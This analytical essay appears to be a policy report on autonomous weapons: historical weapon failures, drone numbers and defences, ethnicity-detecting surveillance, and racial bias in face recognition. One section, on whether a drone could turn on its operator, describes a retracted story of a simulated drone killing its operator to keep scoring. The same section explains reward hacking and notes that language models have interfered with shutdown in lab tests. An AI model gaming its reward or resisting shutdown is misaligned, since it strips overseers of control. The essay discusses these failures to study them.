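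*Machine Failing* traces the errors further back, to a way of buying software in which soldiers first try it when it is too late to change the design. In one of its examples, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's software gradually lost precision in tracking missiles when the computer ran for long periods without a restart. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they hadn't prioritized it because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for that long.

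On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. People bear more of the responsibility for this attack. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack, although the ship's own radar showed that it was climbing.

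The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the Aegis air-defence system on the ship that shot down the airliner had worked as designed and collected accurate data. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the aircraft. But a system that works as designed can still mislead people. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history of the incident, explains that the computer had changed the number by which the crew tracked the airliner and given the old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, his crew told him that it was descending, which was true of the jet.

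The ship's displays also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a gun battle the crew had to compare readings taken at different times. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had pushed for an indicator for this when the system was in development in the 1970s. After the shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended looking into one.

The *Vincennes* case is evidence that a human with the final say will not reliably stop a mistake. It is not an example of an autonomous weapon out of control, because a person decided to fire. Software that checked the altitude readings directly would have found that the plane was climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged that the plane was an airliner, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its superior radar, had better information.

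People do sometimes overrule a computer. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov had a good reason to doubt his computer, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had been expecting an attack, and everything they thought they saw was consistent with one.

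A broken part probably caused the accident that sounds most like a robot running amok. On 12 October 2007, at the Lohatla training ground in South Africa, a computerised anti-aircraft gun fired on the soldiers around it, killing nine and wounding 15. An early report, Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), said the gun swung wildly and emptied its magazine while an officer tried in vain to stop it. Three days later, the defence minister told parliament that the burst had lasted an eighth of a second, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

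The two accounts can't both be true, since firing even 250 shells in an eighth of a second would mean a rate of 2,000 a second. The official version is more plausible. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, so one short burst in the wrong direction could hit several crews. Technicians had also just finished repairing the gun. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in a part connected to the gun's hand-operated controls. The army was judging its own equipment, but *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that a police investigation also found a mechanical fault and cleared the software.

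The gun had not selected the soldiers as targets, but the case shows the limit of any off switch, because nobody can react in an eighth of a second. The soldiers would have been safe only where the gun couldn't point.

### Whether a drone could turn on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had learned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. Hamilton said the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes refused permission, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to refuse permission.

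News outlets around the world reported this as a real test in a simulator. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment, although he still considered the outcome plausible.

So the story isn't evidence about any drone, simulated or real, but the problem it describes is real. Engineers often train software by giving it a score to increase, and sometimes it learns to do so in a way they didn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which boats earned points by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

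Software can also learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Colijn and Podar apply both ideas to weapons. They imagine a system tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire in an area that starts attacking building sites and fireworks because they are loud too. They also imagine a surveillance drone that learned to track enemy movements and begins tracking aid convoys. Both cases are hypothetical, but they resemble failures that have occurred in games and simulators closely enough to take seriously.

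To kill its operator as in Hamilton's story, a drone would need software that could work out that the operator's refusals lowered its score, find the operator, and plan an attack. Today's attack drones use small recognition programs that engineers train on labelled pictures, and these do nothing like this. Language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in some laboratory tests, but they can plan over many steps, which a drone's recognition software can't do.

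The danger would grow if armies trained drones by trial and error and gave them broad goals, such as keeping a road clear. Even then, people would have to build, arm and launch them. In a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Scharre said that robots building and launching other robots are not "in the cards anytime in the near future".

A weapon is more likely to act against its orders for a mundane reason, such as a software fault, than for a dramatic one. Eight American F-22 fighters once lost all their onboard computer systems at the same moment, when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The pilots nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had missed the fault, even though the crossing was predictable. A similar fault in armed drones could affect every drone running the same software on the same day.

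An enemy could also cause the failure on purpose. A soldier ordered by radio to attack his own side will probably assume it's a trick, and a pilot given the coordinates of his own base will assume it's an error. A drone will follow such orders unless someone has programmed it to reject them. Scharre therefore worries about hackers turning a whole fleet on its owners. Even a drone that never fires could cause trouble if it ignored commands, because friendly troops would have to avoid it as they would a minefield.

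Opposing drones might also react to each other in ways that neither side planned. Scharre compares this to the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. Regulators have since expanded the use of automatic trading pauses when prices fall too fast, but nobody can impose a pause on two armies at war.

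### How many drones there are and what they cost

A defender's chances depend heavily on how many drones arrive. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Both governments have reason to exaggerate, and Putin's figure covers drones of many types. But even if the true numbers are half as large, both countries make small drones on a scale that seemed fanciful when *Slaughterbots* came out in 2017.

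A basic attack quadcopter costs roughly $400 to $500. One Ukrainian company sells a terminal guidance module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. At those prices, a million guided quadcopters would cost $450 million to $600 million. A drone that had to search for people would need better software and perhaps a better computer, but that needn't be expensive either. Tom's Hardware reports that the cheapest versions of the Nvidia computer found in the Zaporizhzhia drone cost $249.

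Governments can't easily cut off the supply of these computers. American export controls cover the powerful chips in data centres but not these computers, which Nvidia sells to students and start-ups. Nvidia says it doesn't sell them in Russia and can't track them once they are on the second-hand market.

These figures leave little reason to doubt that governments could mass-produce small lethal drones. Scharre's doubt that governments would build them as weapons of mass destruction has held up better. Nobody is known to have stockpiled small autonomous drones for killing civilians, let alone the million in Russell's imagined container.

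### Jamming, nets, decoys and interceptors

Jamming has been one of the main defences against small drones in Ukraine, and autonomy weakens it more than the others. A drone that flies without a radio link also gives less warning, because defenders often find drones by picking up their transmissions. The group of drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia sent out none. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on defence technology, told UNN that Russia could use AI to make its strike drones harder for Ukrainian electronic intelligence to detect.

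But a drone still makes noise, and a Ukrainian network called Zvook listens for it with stations that cost about $500 each. The Decoder, drawing on CSIS, reports that the network can recognise a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away and pass on the warning within 12 seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes almost three minutes to travel that far, so people nearby could have more than two and a half minutes to take shelter. The network covers about 20,000 square kilometres. If every station reached its full range with no overlap, about 280 would be enough, and they would cost about $140,000 in total. The real number must be higher, but warning people about drones is evidently much cheaper than shooting them down.

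Nets work whether or not a drone uses radio. Scharre raised chicken wire as a defence in 2017, and Zaporizhzhia's defences now include roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting. People there have also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image-recognition software. The amount of netting suggests that the authorities consider it worth the money, but doesn't show how many drones it has stopped.

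Recognition software can make errors that no person would make. Scharre cites a 2015 study in which image-recognition programs labelled patterns that looked like static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Software has improved since, and an attacker who gets pictures of disguised tanks can retrain it on them. Deception can also endanger civilians, because a drone that misses the propane tank still has its explosives and may hit something else. A whole population also can't wear disguises every time people go out.

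Interceptors have the clearest record. According to the Ukrainian air force, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys on one night in September 2025, and Ukraine shot down or jammed about 750 of them. More than 50 got through. Most were large, long-range drones of a kind that Ukraine had been fighting for three years, so the result may not apply to thousands of small ones launched from nearby. The military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko told UNN that Ukraine still hadn't fully solved the problem of newer, jet-powered drones and should have begun preparing for them in January 2024.

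The percentage is also misleading for larger attacks. If defenders always stopped 93 percent, 700 out of 10,000 drones would get through. But interceptors run out and crews can fire only so fast. If the same defenders could stop at most 750 drones a night, 9,250 out of 10,000 would get through. A real defence probably falls between these cases, and a surprise attack would push it towards the second.

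Ukraine increasingly destroys long-range drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand. That favors the defender, but an interceptor used against a $500 quadcopter costs several times more than its target. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* adds that swarms and small or very low-flying drones are hard to detect.

Several defences work against drones that use no radio, and some are cheap, so Scharre's doubt that such drones would be unstoppable still holds. But so far, defenders have mostly set up these defences where drones had already killed people.

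### What a mass attack on civilians would still need

Autonomy would reduce the training attackers need. According to CSIS, soldiers in Ukraine learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. But small quadcopters have short ranges, so attackers would still have to launch the armed drones from inside or near the city. At 100 drones per container, as in the launcher announced in 2026, an attack with 10,000 drones would take 100 containers, and the attackers would have to get them all into place without the police or a foreign intelligence service noticing.

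Ordinary buildings are a serious obstacle too. The first wave might find crowds in the street, but the survivors would go indoors and close the doors and windows. A drone with a charge just big enough to kill one person can't do much to a brick wall, and one that waits outside has only minutes of battery left. Bigger charges could break through, but they need bigger drones, so fewer would fit in each container.

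To kill a large part of a city's population, the attacker would therefore probably have to send waves of drones for days. The comparison with a nuclear weapon is weakest here, because a nuclear bomb does most of its killing before anyone can respond. After the first wave of drones, the defending government could search for the launch sites, people could flee or hang up nets, and foreign governments might intervene.

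Scharre's doubts about terrorists are the most convincing here. A group might smuggle in enough drones for one attack, perhaps killing hundreds of people, but it would struggle to resupply once the police were looking for it. An invading army could launch more waves, though it would have to defend its launch sites and supply lines as in any other war.

A government attacking people under its control would face the fewest obstacles. It already has the warehouses, roads and air defences, and it can forbid people to leave. It could attack the same neighbourhood every night for a month, and nobody would be in a position to shoot down its drones.

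## Whether a drone can pick out people by race or ethnicity

A government can kill members of an ethnic group without software that recognises them if it repeatedly attacks the neighbourhood where they live. Armies can already do this. A government could also load its drones with photographs of people it has listed as members of the group, but finding listed people from the air still works badly, though it is improving. A third method is to use software that guesses a stranger's ethnicity from their face or clothes. Chinese companies have built software of this kind for police cameras, but a weapon that relied on it would probably kill many people outside the intended group.

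### Attacking the places where a group lives

An attacker who knows that a town is Kurdish doesn't need to check the ethnicity of each person in it. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed thousands of people. In Darfur, from 2003, the Sudanese air force and allied militias attacked villages of the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. Drones could also target an ethnic group by attacking the places where it lives, either by flying to fixed coordinates or by using software that detects people but can't tell them apart.

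Where groups live side by side, killers have relied heavily on papers and local knowledge. Rwandan identity cards recorded whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi, and militiamen checked them at roadblocks during the 1994 genocide. Neighbours pointed out Tutsi families. The militias also chose victims by place, attacking churches where Tutsi had gathered for safety. Some killers judged by appearance, and they killed some Hutu who they thought looked Tutsi.

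Police can also target a group by watching the places where its members gather. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021) reports that a contract in Xinjiang, the northwestern Chinese region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, required face-recognition cameras at the entrance of each of the 967 mosques in one county. Nearly everyone who enters a mosque is Muslim, so the cameras can pick out Muslims without having to detect anyone's religion.

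This history suggests that a lack of ethnicity-detecting software has never prevented a genocide. But a drone can't read an identity card in someone's pocket or question a neighbour. In a mixed city, it would have to recognise faces or guess ethnicity from appearance, so the quality of its software would matter.

### Finding listed people from the air

If a government already has a list of the people it wants to kill, the drone's software only has to match a face to a stored photograph, without identifying anyone's ethnicity. Governments can often find listed people without using their faces. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) describes a 2018 case in which a camera filmed a Uyghur man's car, and a computer matched the number plate to his identity number and sent an alert.

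Faces are hard to recognise from a drone because the camera looks down at an angle, often from far away and while moving. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 150 papers and concluded that face recognition may lose more accuracy when moved from ground to air than any other task it covered. VGGFace, an older program, recognised 99 percent of faces in a standard set of ground photographs, but on drone video it recognised 17 percent when people cooperated and 5 percent when the drone filmed them covertly.

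Detecting a person takes much less detail. The American camera system Gorgon Stare could film a 10-by-10-kilometre area of a city from 7 kilometres up. Its resolution of about 15 centimetres per pixel was enough to track a person through the streets, but a face would fill roughly one pixel.

The largest effort to close this gap is BRIAR, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in November 2021 and was planned to last 48 months. According to IARPA's *Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (2025), it aims to identify people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from drones and watchtowers. Its researchers filmed volunteers outdoors and compared the videos with stored pictures of the same people in different clothes, so that software couldn't identify them by their clothing.

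One of the leading BRIAR systems still misses many people. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) set their system so that 1 percent of searches for people who weren't on the list produced a false match. Using faces alone, it missed 57 percent of listed people whose faces were visible, and 82 percent when something hid the face or the head was less than 20 pixels high. Adding body shape and way of walking cut these figures to 45 and 69 percent. But a government would need suitable pictures or video of each person's body and walk, and most governments have only a passport photograph.

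Steep angles seem to reduce the accuracy of face recognition more than distance does. *Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?* (2024) reports a test on BRIAR videos with a threshold that allowed one false match in a thousand comparisons. The program correctly matched 44 percent of faces at close range, 34 percent from more than 300 metres away, and only 13 percent from drones. Its designers hadn't built it for steep angles and used only one picture from each video, so a newer program would probably do better. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) also treats drone video as one of BRIAR's hardest problems, although its drone test involved only 44 people.

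A small attack drone could come much closer than 300 metres, so long-range tests may understate what it could do. Even at close range, though, viewing people from above remains a problem. *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026) reports that an ordinary program's accuracy fell from 70 to 40 percent when the drone's height increased from 3 to 5 metres. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) describes a different task, matching the same person between drone and ground cameras. The software's top match was correct 36 percent of the time with the drone at a height of 10 metres and 16 percent of the time at 15 metres.

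These results will date quickly because face recognition is improving. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports that the best program in a US government test missed 24 percent of people filmed in a sports arena in 2015 and 3 percent in 2024. Recognition was possible at 300 metres with a long lens and cooperative people, but was much less accurate at 650 metres and beyond. In January 2026 the US Special Operations Command asked companies about face recognition that works at up to 100 metres in any light (Biometric Update, *USSOCOM maps future of battlefield identity intelligence, biometrics*). It wanted the software for handheld devices and fixed cameras, not for drones that attack on their own.

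Better cameras and software won't help when a scarf or mask covers most of the face. Longer lists also lead to more errors. The database in Liu and colleagues' test held about 1,100 people. A list of 50,000 would give the software about 45 times as many chances to match a passer-by to the wrong person, so the attacker would have to accept more false matches or set a stricter threshold and miss more of the people on the list.

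### Software that guesses ethnicity

Software that classifies strangers as Uyghur or not is a separate product from software that recognises a known person. Healy estimates that developers would need thousands of pictures of Uyghur faces, and that people would probably have to spend thousands of hours sorting and labelling them by hand. Several Chinese companies have evidently done this work.

Much of the evidence comes from IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry and employs Healy. In November 2019 it reported that Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, was advertising a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han, China's majority group. Hikvision promised at least 90 percent accuracy for features including ethnicity, sex, glasses and beards. It deleted the page after IPVM asked about it.

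A year later, IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) described a confidential test report that IPVM had found on Huawei's website. In January 2018, Huawei tested face-recognition software from another Chinese company, Megvii, on its equipment. The report listed a "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and marked it as passed. Huawei replied that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application, and later that it doesn't develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said it doesn't design its products to target or label ethnic groups, but wouldn't discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called IPVM's article slander and said the country's use of face recognition didn't target any ethnic group.

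Huawei's first reply effectively confirms that the test took place. It is less clear whether police used that product, but Chinese authorities did ask for the function. The Next Web (2021) reported that IPVM had found 12 government projects that required Uyghur detection. Healy quotes tenders from Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu, all outside Xinjiang. He also describes police software from Dahua, the second-largest camera maker, that offered "real-time Uyghur warnings", and an Alibaba service that could flag Uyghur faces in online pictures and videos.

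Hikvision eventually admitted that it had offered minority recognition and told a Danish newspaper that it had "removed the function", according to IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*. In July 2022 it said again that it had stopped. But that December, a county on the southern island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract for Hikvision technology that included Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for religious freedom, quotes the options the software had to offer for each face: "unknown, non-minority, Uyghur."

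This is strong evidence that police wanted such software and that companies built it, but weak evidence of how well it works. Hikvision's 90 percent figure comes from an advertisement, and we can't infer an error rate from a pass in Huawei's test. A guide from another company, Kingsoft, gave an example in which its software produced a confidence score of 48.7 percent that a face was Uyghur.

Fixed cameras also get much better pictures than drones, since people walk towards the cameras through doors and gates. Guessing someone's ethnicity may take less detail than identifying them, so software might manage it from further away. The BRIAR tests don't show whether it can, because they measured only whether software could identify individuals. But a program that relies on facial features will fail when the face isn't visible.

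### Why ethnicity often isn't visible

Ethnicity can depend on ancestry, language, religion, what people call themselves, or what an official wrote on a form. A camera records only visible features such as faces, skin, hair and clothes, and the software learns which of them tend to go with each ethnic label in its training pictures. Every ethnicity classifier therefore detects a proxy for ethnicity, just as software for identifying fighters who don't wear uniforms detects a proxy for being a fighter.

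Kallenborn has a point that signs of ethnicity are often visible. Many Uyghurs look different from most Han, which makes them one of the easier pairs of groups to tell apart. But many ethnic and religious wars have been between people who look much alike, such as Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks in Bosnia, or Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. Rwandans sometimes couldn't tell who was Tutsi by looking, so it is hard to see how software could do so reliably from above.

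A camera can measure skin colour, but shade and sunlight change the measurement, and skin colour varies within every group and overlaps between groups. In Darfur, it would often have been useless for picking out targets, since many people in the Arab militias were as dark-skinned as the villagers they attacked.

Clothes are easier to see from the air than faces. The Future of Life Institute includes religious dress among the features it fears autonomous weapons could use to select people. Dress can clearly mark some religious communities, but many members don't wear it, and people can change their clothes once they learn that drones are looking for them. Dahua's software could analyse beards as well as ethnicity, but beards are also an unreliable marker because plenty of men outside any given minority have them.

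The people who label the training pictures also affect what the software learns. Hikvision once advertised jobs labelling images and video in Xinjiang and required applicants to be Han. Healy says it is unclear which projects the work was for. If Han workers labelled faces by eye as Uyghur or not, the software would learn who looks Uyghur to them, which is not the same as who is Uyghur.

### How a fairly accurate weapon could kill mostly the wrong people

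Even a good proxy can fail badly when the group is small. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 inhabitants, and 5 percent of them (the base rate) belong to the group the attacker wants to kill. The software correctly flags 90 percent of members and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

The group has 50,000 members, so the software flags 45,000 of them and misses 5,000. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 950,000 people in the city, which is 47,500 people. Of the 92,500 people it flags, 51 percent don't belong to the group.

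The table shows how the result changes with the size of the group and the error rate. In every row, the software finds 90 percent of the group's members.

| Group's share of the city | Share of outsiders wrongly flagged | Members flagged | Outsiders flagged | Outsiders as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 51% |
| 5% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
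| 50% | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 5% |

Software that works tolerably when the target group is half of a city's population could therefore be useless when the group is a small minority, even if its accuracy stays the same. Software with Hikvision's advertised accuracy would produce worse results than those in the first row. If "90 percent accuracy" meant that it classified 90 percent of Uyghurs and 90 percent of everyone else correctly, then in a city of one million people, 5 percent of them Uyghur, it would flag 95,000 non-Uyghurs, who would make up 68 percent of everyone flagged. If only one person in a thousand were Uyghur, non-Uyghurs would make up 99 percent of those flagged.

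British police have had the same problem. *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, an article on the ICRC's blog, cites figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained on police searches for wanted people in crowds. On average, 95 percent of the matches were wrong, and at London's Notting Hill Carnival 98 percent were. Hardly anyone in the crowd was on the list, so even misjudging a small share of the faces scanned produced far more false matches than true ones. The figures are several years old, and newer software makes fewer errors. But a police officer can check someone's identity after a false match, while a drone that attacks immediately leaves no time for a check.

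Sending more drones increases the number of people wrongly flagged. If ten drones each checked every resident, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging any given outsider, about 40 percent of outsiders, or around 380,000 people, would be flagged at least once. Drones with the same software would often misjudge the same faces, so the real number would be lower, but probably still well above the 47,500 expected from one drone.

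This is a serious problem for Russell's scenario of a swarm that kills only one ethnic group. In the first example, more than half of the victims would be people the attacker didn't mean to kill, quite possibly including his own supporters. The weapon would be indiscriminate even by his standards. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 percent would make the swarm much more selective, but it would still kill 9,500 people outside the targeted group. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't make the attack lawful, because genocide is illegal however precisely it is carried out.

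A perpetrator might not care about killing people outside the targeted group. The Rwandan militias kept killing even though they had mistaken some Hutu for Tutsi, and a government that wants to terrify a minority into leaving may accept an error of 17 percent. Such errors therefore give the intended victims little protection. But an attacker who doesn't care about errors also has less need for a classifier, because he can attack the districts where most of the group lives. Ethnicity-detecting software would be most useful to an attacker who wants to spare most outsiders but will tolerate killing some, in a city where the groups live mixed together.

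### Whether anyone has built such a weapon

None of the autonomous attacks reported from Libya and Ukraine is a documented case of ethnic targeting. The reported targets were soldiers, convoys, fuel tanks and military equipment. The Future of Life Institute warns that autonomous weapons could make ethnic cleansing and genocide more likely, but gives no example of one being set to attack an ethnic group. It also says that some companies were interested in developing lethal systems and so refused to pledge not to weaponise face recognition.

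The Chinese systems alert police, who decide what to do. That can be terrible for the person they detain, but the systems aren't autonomous weapons. American special forces also use face recognition before an attack. According to SOFREP's *Evening Brief*, an Army special forces command bought five licences so that its intelligence analysts could identify people with Clearview AI, which searches billions of online pictures for a face.

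Proving that someone had used an ethnic target profile would be difficult. Investigators would probably need to recover readable software, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, because the pattern of deaths alone might not be enough. If every victim came from the same minority, the drones might have been programmed to detect that minority's features, or their owner might have sent them to its neighbourhood to attack anyone there.

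## Whether recognition errors fall more heavily on some racial groups

Even when nobody means to target an ethnic group, software can make more mistakes about members of that group. Some face-recognition programs make far more mistakes with African and Asian faces than with European ones. The gaps are much smaller for software that only detects people, and some tests found none. Most of this evidence comes from portraits and car cameras, so it is a poor guide to what an armed drone would do.

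### How software can copy people's bias

People's decisions about whom to shoot were racially biased long before armies used AI. In 2002 the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues asked volunteers to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones in a video game. Under time pressure, the volunteers shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men. In a later study of police officers, race still affected how fast the officers reacted but had much less effect on whom they shot.

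In war, people also judge others by age, sex and location. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a drone strike zone as combatants unless intelligence showed after their deaths that they were not. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier SIPRI paper (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), gives this kind of assumption as an example of targeting bias unrelated to AI.

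Software can learn such judgements from the labels it is trained on. Engineers who want a program to recognise fighters need pictures that people have labelled "fighter" or "civilian". Suppose an army has footage of 1,000 men from each of two ethnic groups, and 100 men in each group are fighters. Its analysts label all the fighters correctly, but they also label 2 percent of the first group's civilians as fighters, and 6 percent of the second group's. A program that learned these labels perfectly would wrongly flag 18 civilians from the first group and 54 from the second. The army would not find these errors by testing the program against its analysts' labels, because the program would match every label.

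Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that bias is a social problem as well as a technical one, so technical fixes alone won't remove it. The example supports her argument, because training the program on more footage labeled by the same analysts would only teach it their prejudice more thoroughly.

Gaps in the training data can do similar damage. Blanchard and Bruun warn that software meant to recognise protected buildings might treat Western churches as the standard and do worse on places of worship elsewhere. In 2021, the Israeli military's Gospel software, which proposes targets to bomb, lacked examples of what not to attack. According to the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, the military had discarded its records of things that analysts had examined and judged not to be targets.

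A target profile can be biased even if every label is correct. At SIPRI's 2025 workshop, experts considered a drone that attacks temporary command centres, identified partly by how people move around a building. They worried that it could mistake local religious practices for enemy activity. Such a drone could destroy one community's places of worship even if it didn't measure skin colour.

The last safeguard is the person who checks the software's output, but people tend to trust computers too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. SIPRI adds that when software proposes many targets quickly, checking can become a formality. An autonomous weapon attacks without that check, so any bias that testers missed directly affects whom it attacks.

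### False matches in face recognition

The best measurements of racial bias come from face recognition, because governments hold millions of photographs of people whose sex and country of birth they know. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 programs from 99 developers. The tests used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from visa, border and police databases.

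In one NIST test, programs judged whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. Among programs from American developers, American Indians had the highest false match rate. Some programs from Asian developers had no large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training pictures matter, although NIST didn't test the cause. When programs searched 1.6 million police mugshots, African American women had the most false matches. Some programs avoided this disparity, and those with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

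That study is now seven years old, and the gaps have not disappeared. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a search test with photographs of people born in West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia and South Asia. One program produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. With another program, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

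The 200-fold gap partly reflects who was in the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances to find a lookalike. NIST also estimates the false match rate per comparison, which largely removes this effect. That rate was about 4 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women in one program and about 60 times as high in another. Whether an army's face recognition is badly biased therefore depends heavily on which program it buys.

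These false matches happen even with clear, well-lit portraits, so a better camera won't fix them. A program normally uses the same match threshold for everyone. If it tends to give higher similarity scores to photos of two different West African women than to photos of two different Polish women, it will falsely match more of the West African pairs.

Unlike false matches, failures to recognise someone depend strongly on picture quality. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of too little light on dark skin, too much light on fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. Racial gaps are much smaller in these failures than in false matches. False matches are also the more dangerous error for a weapon, because they could lead it to attack the wrong person.

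These gaps can matter even when the rates are tiny, because a longer list brings more false matches. Suppose a drone scans a crowd of 10,000 people, none of them on its list of 1,000. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the drone would wrongly match about 10 people, and at 60 times that rate, about 580.

False matches also occur mostly between people from the same part of the world. A drone searching for 1,000 West African militants would therefore endanger West African bystanders far more than European ones, even if its software were equally accurate for both groups. The choice of targets would determine which group suffered most of the errors, and bias in the software could make those errors much more frequent.

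### Whether detectors miss people with darker skin

A drone can find people without identifying them by using a detector, software that draws a box around each person in an image. Most research on racial bias in detectors is about driverless cars, which may hit pedestrians they fail to detect.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well detectors found lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians in pictures of American streets. Precision scores were consistently 4 to 10 percent lower for the darker-skinned group. Low light and obstacles in front of people didn't explain the difference. The training pictures contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians as darker-skinned ones, which may have contributed.

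The main test was small, with 387 lighter-skinned pedestrians and 100 darker-skinned ones. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians. But they found the same pattern in a larger set of pictures and with many versions of the software, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

But a later study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found almost no gap on average. It tested eight detectors on 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, using skin-tone labels from the same collection of street pictures. The detectors missed an average of 30.2 percent of the lighter-skinned people and 29.7 percent of the darker-skinned ones. Three of the eight had a statistically significant gap, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often. The two studies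 used different detectors and measures, which may explain why their results differ.

The gap between adults and children was far larger. The detectors missed 44 percent of children and 24 percent of adults, probably because children take up less of the picture. They also missed women more often than men at night, by about 3 percentage points, but not during the day.

Results from tests on everyday photographs are also mixed. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that YOLOv5, a widely used detector, found 49 percent of darker-skinned people and 55 percent of lighter-skinned people. In *FACET* (2023), a detector scored worst on the darkest skin tones, by more than 4 percentage points under strict scoring, which requires the software's box to fit the person closely. Part of that gap may therefore come from poorly fitted boxes rather than missed people.

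*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that YOLO11, a newer relative of YOLOv5, differed little across the groups tested, detecting about 82 to 83 percent of people in each. The YOLOv5 test used different pictures, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the software.

The same detector can look biased or fair depending on the test. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a detector generally did better on lighter skin. When the researchers used 1,000 pictures for each skin tone, it still did better on lighter skin by one measure, but another measure, based on the detector's confidence, showed no significant gap.

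The evidence is more consistent for software that detects faces, a step that comes before recognising them. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether such software favours men or women, but that in all of them it tended to perform worse on darker-skinned people. Among programs that detect whole bodies, some seem to have a gap of a few points and others none.

### Why these results transfer poorly to drones

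Wilson's team found that people couldn't reliably judge the skin colour of pedestrians who looked small in the picture, so the team studied only pedestrians whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, about 100 by 100. A person on the ground can look much smaller than that in a drone's image. At that size, skin colour probably matters less, though the contrast between the person and the ground could still matter.

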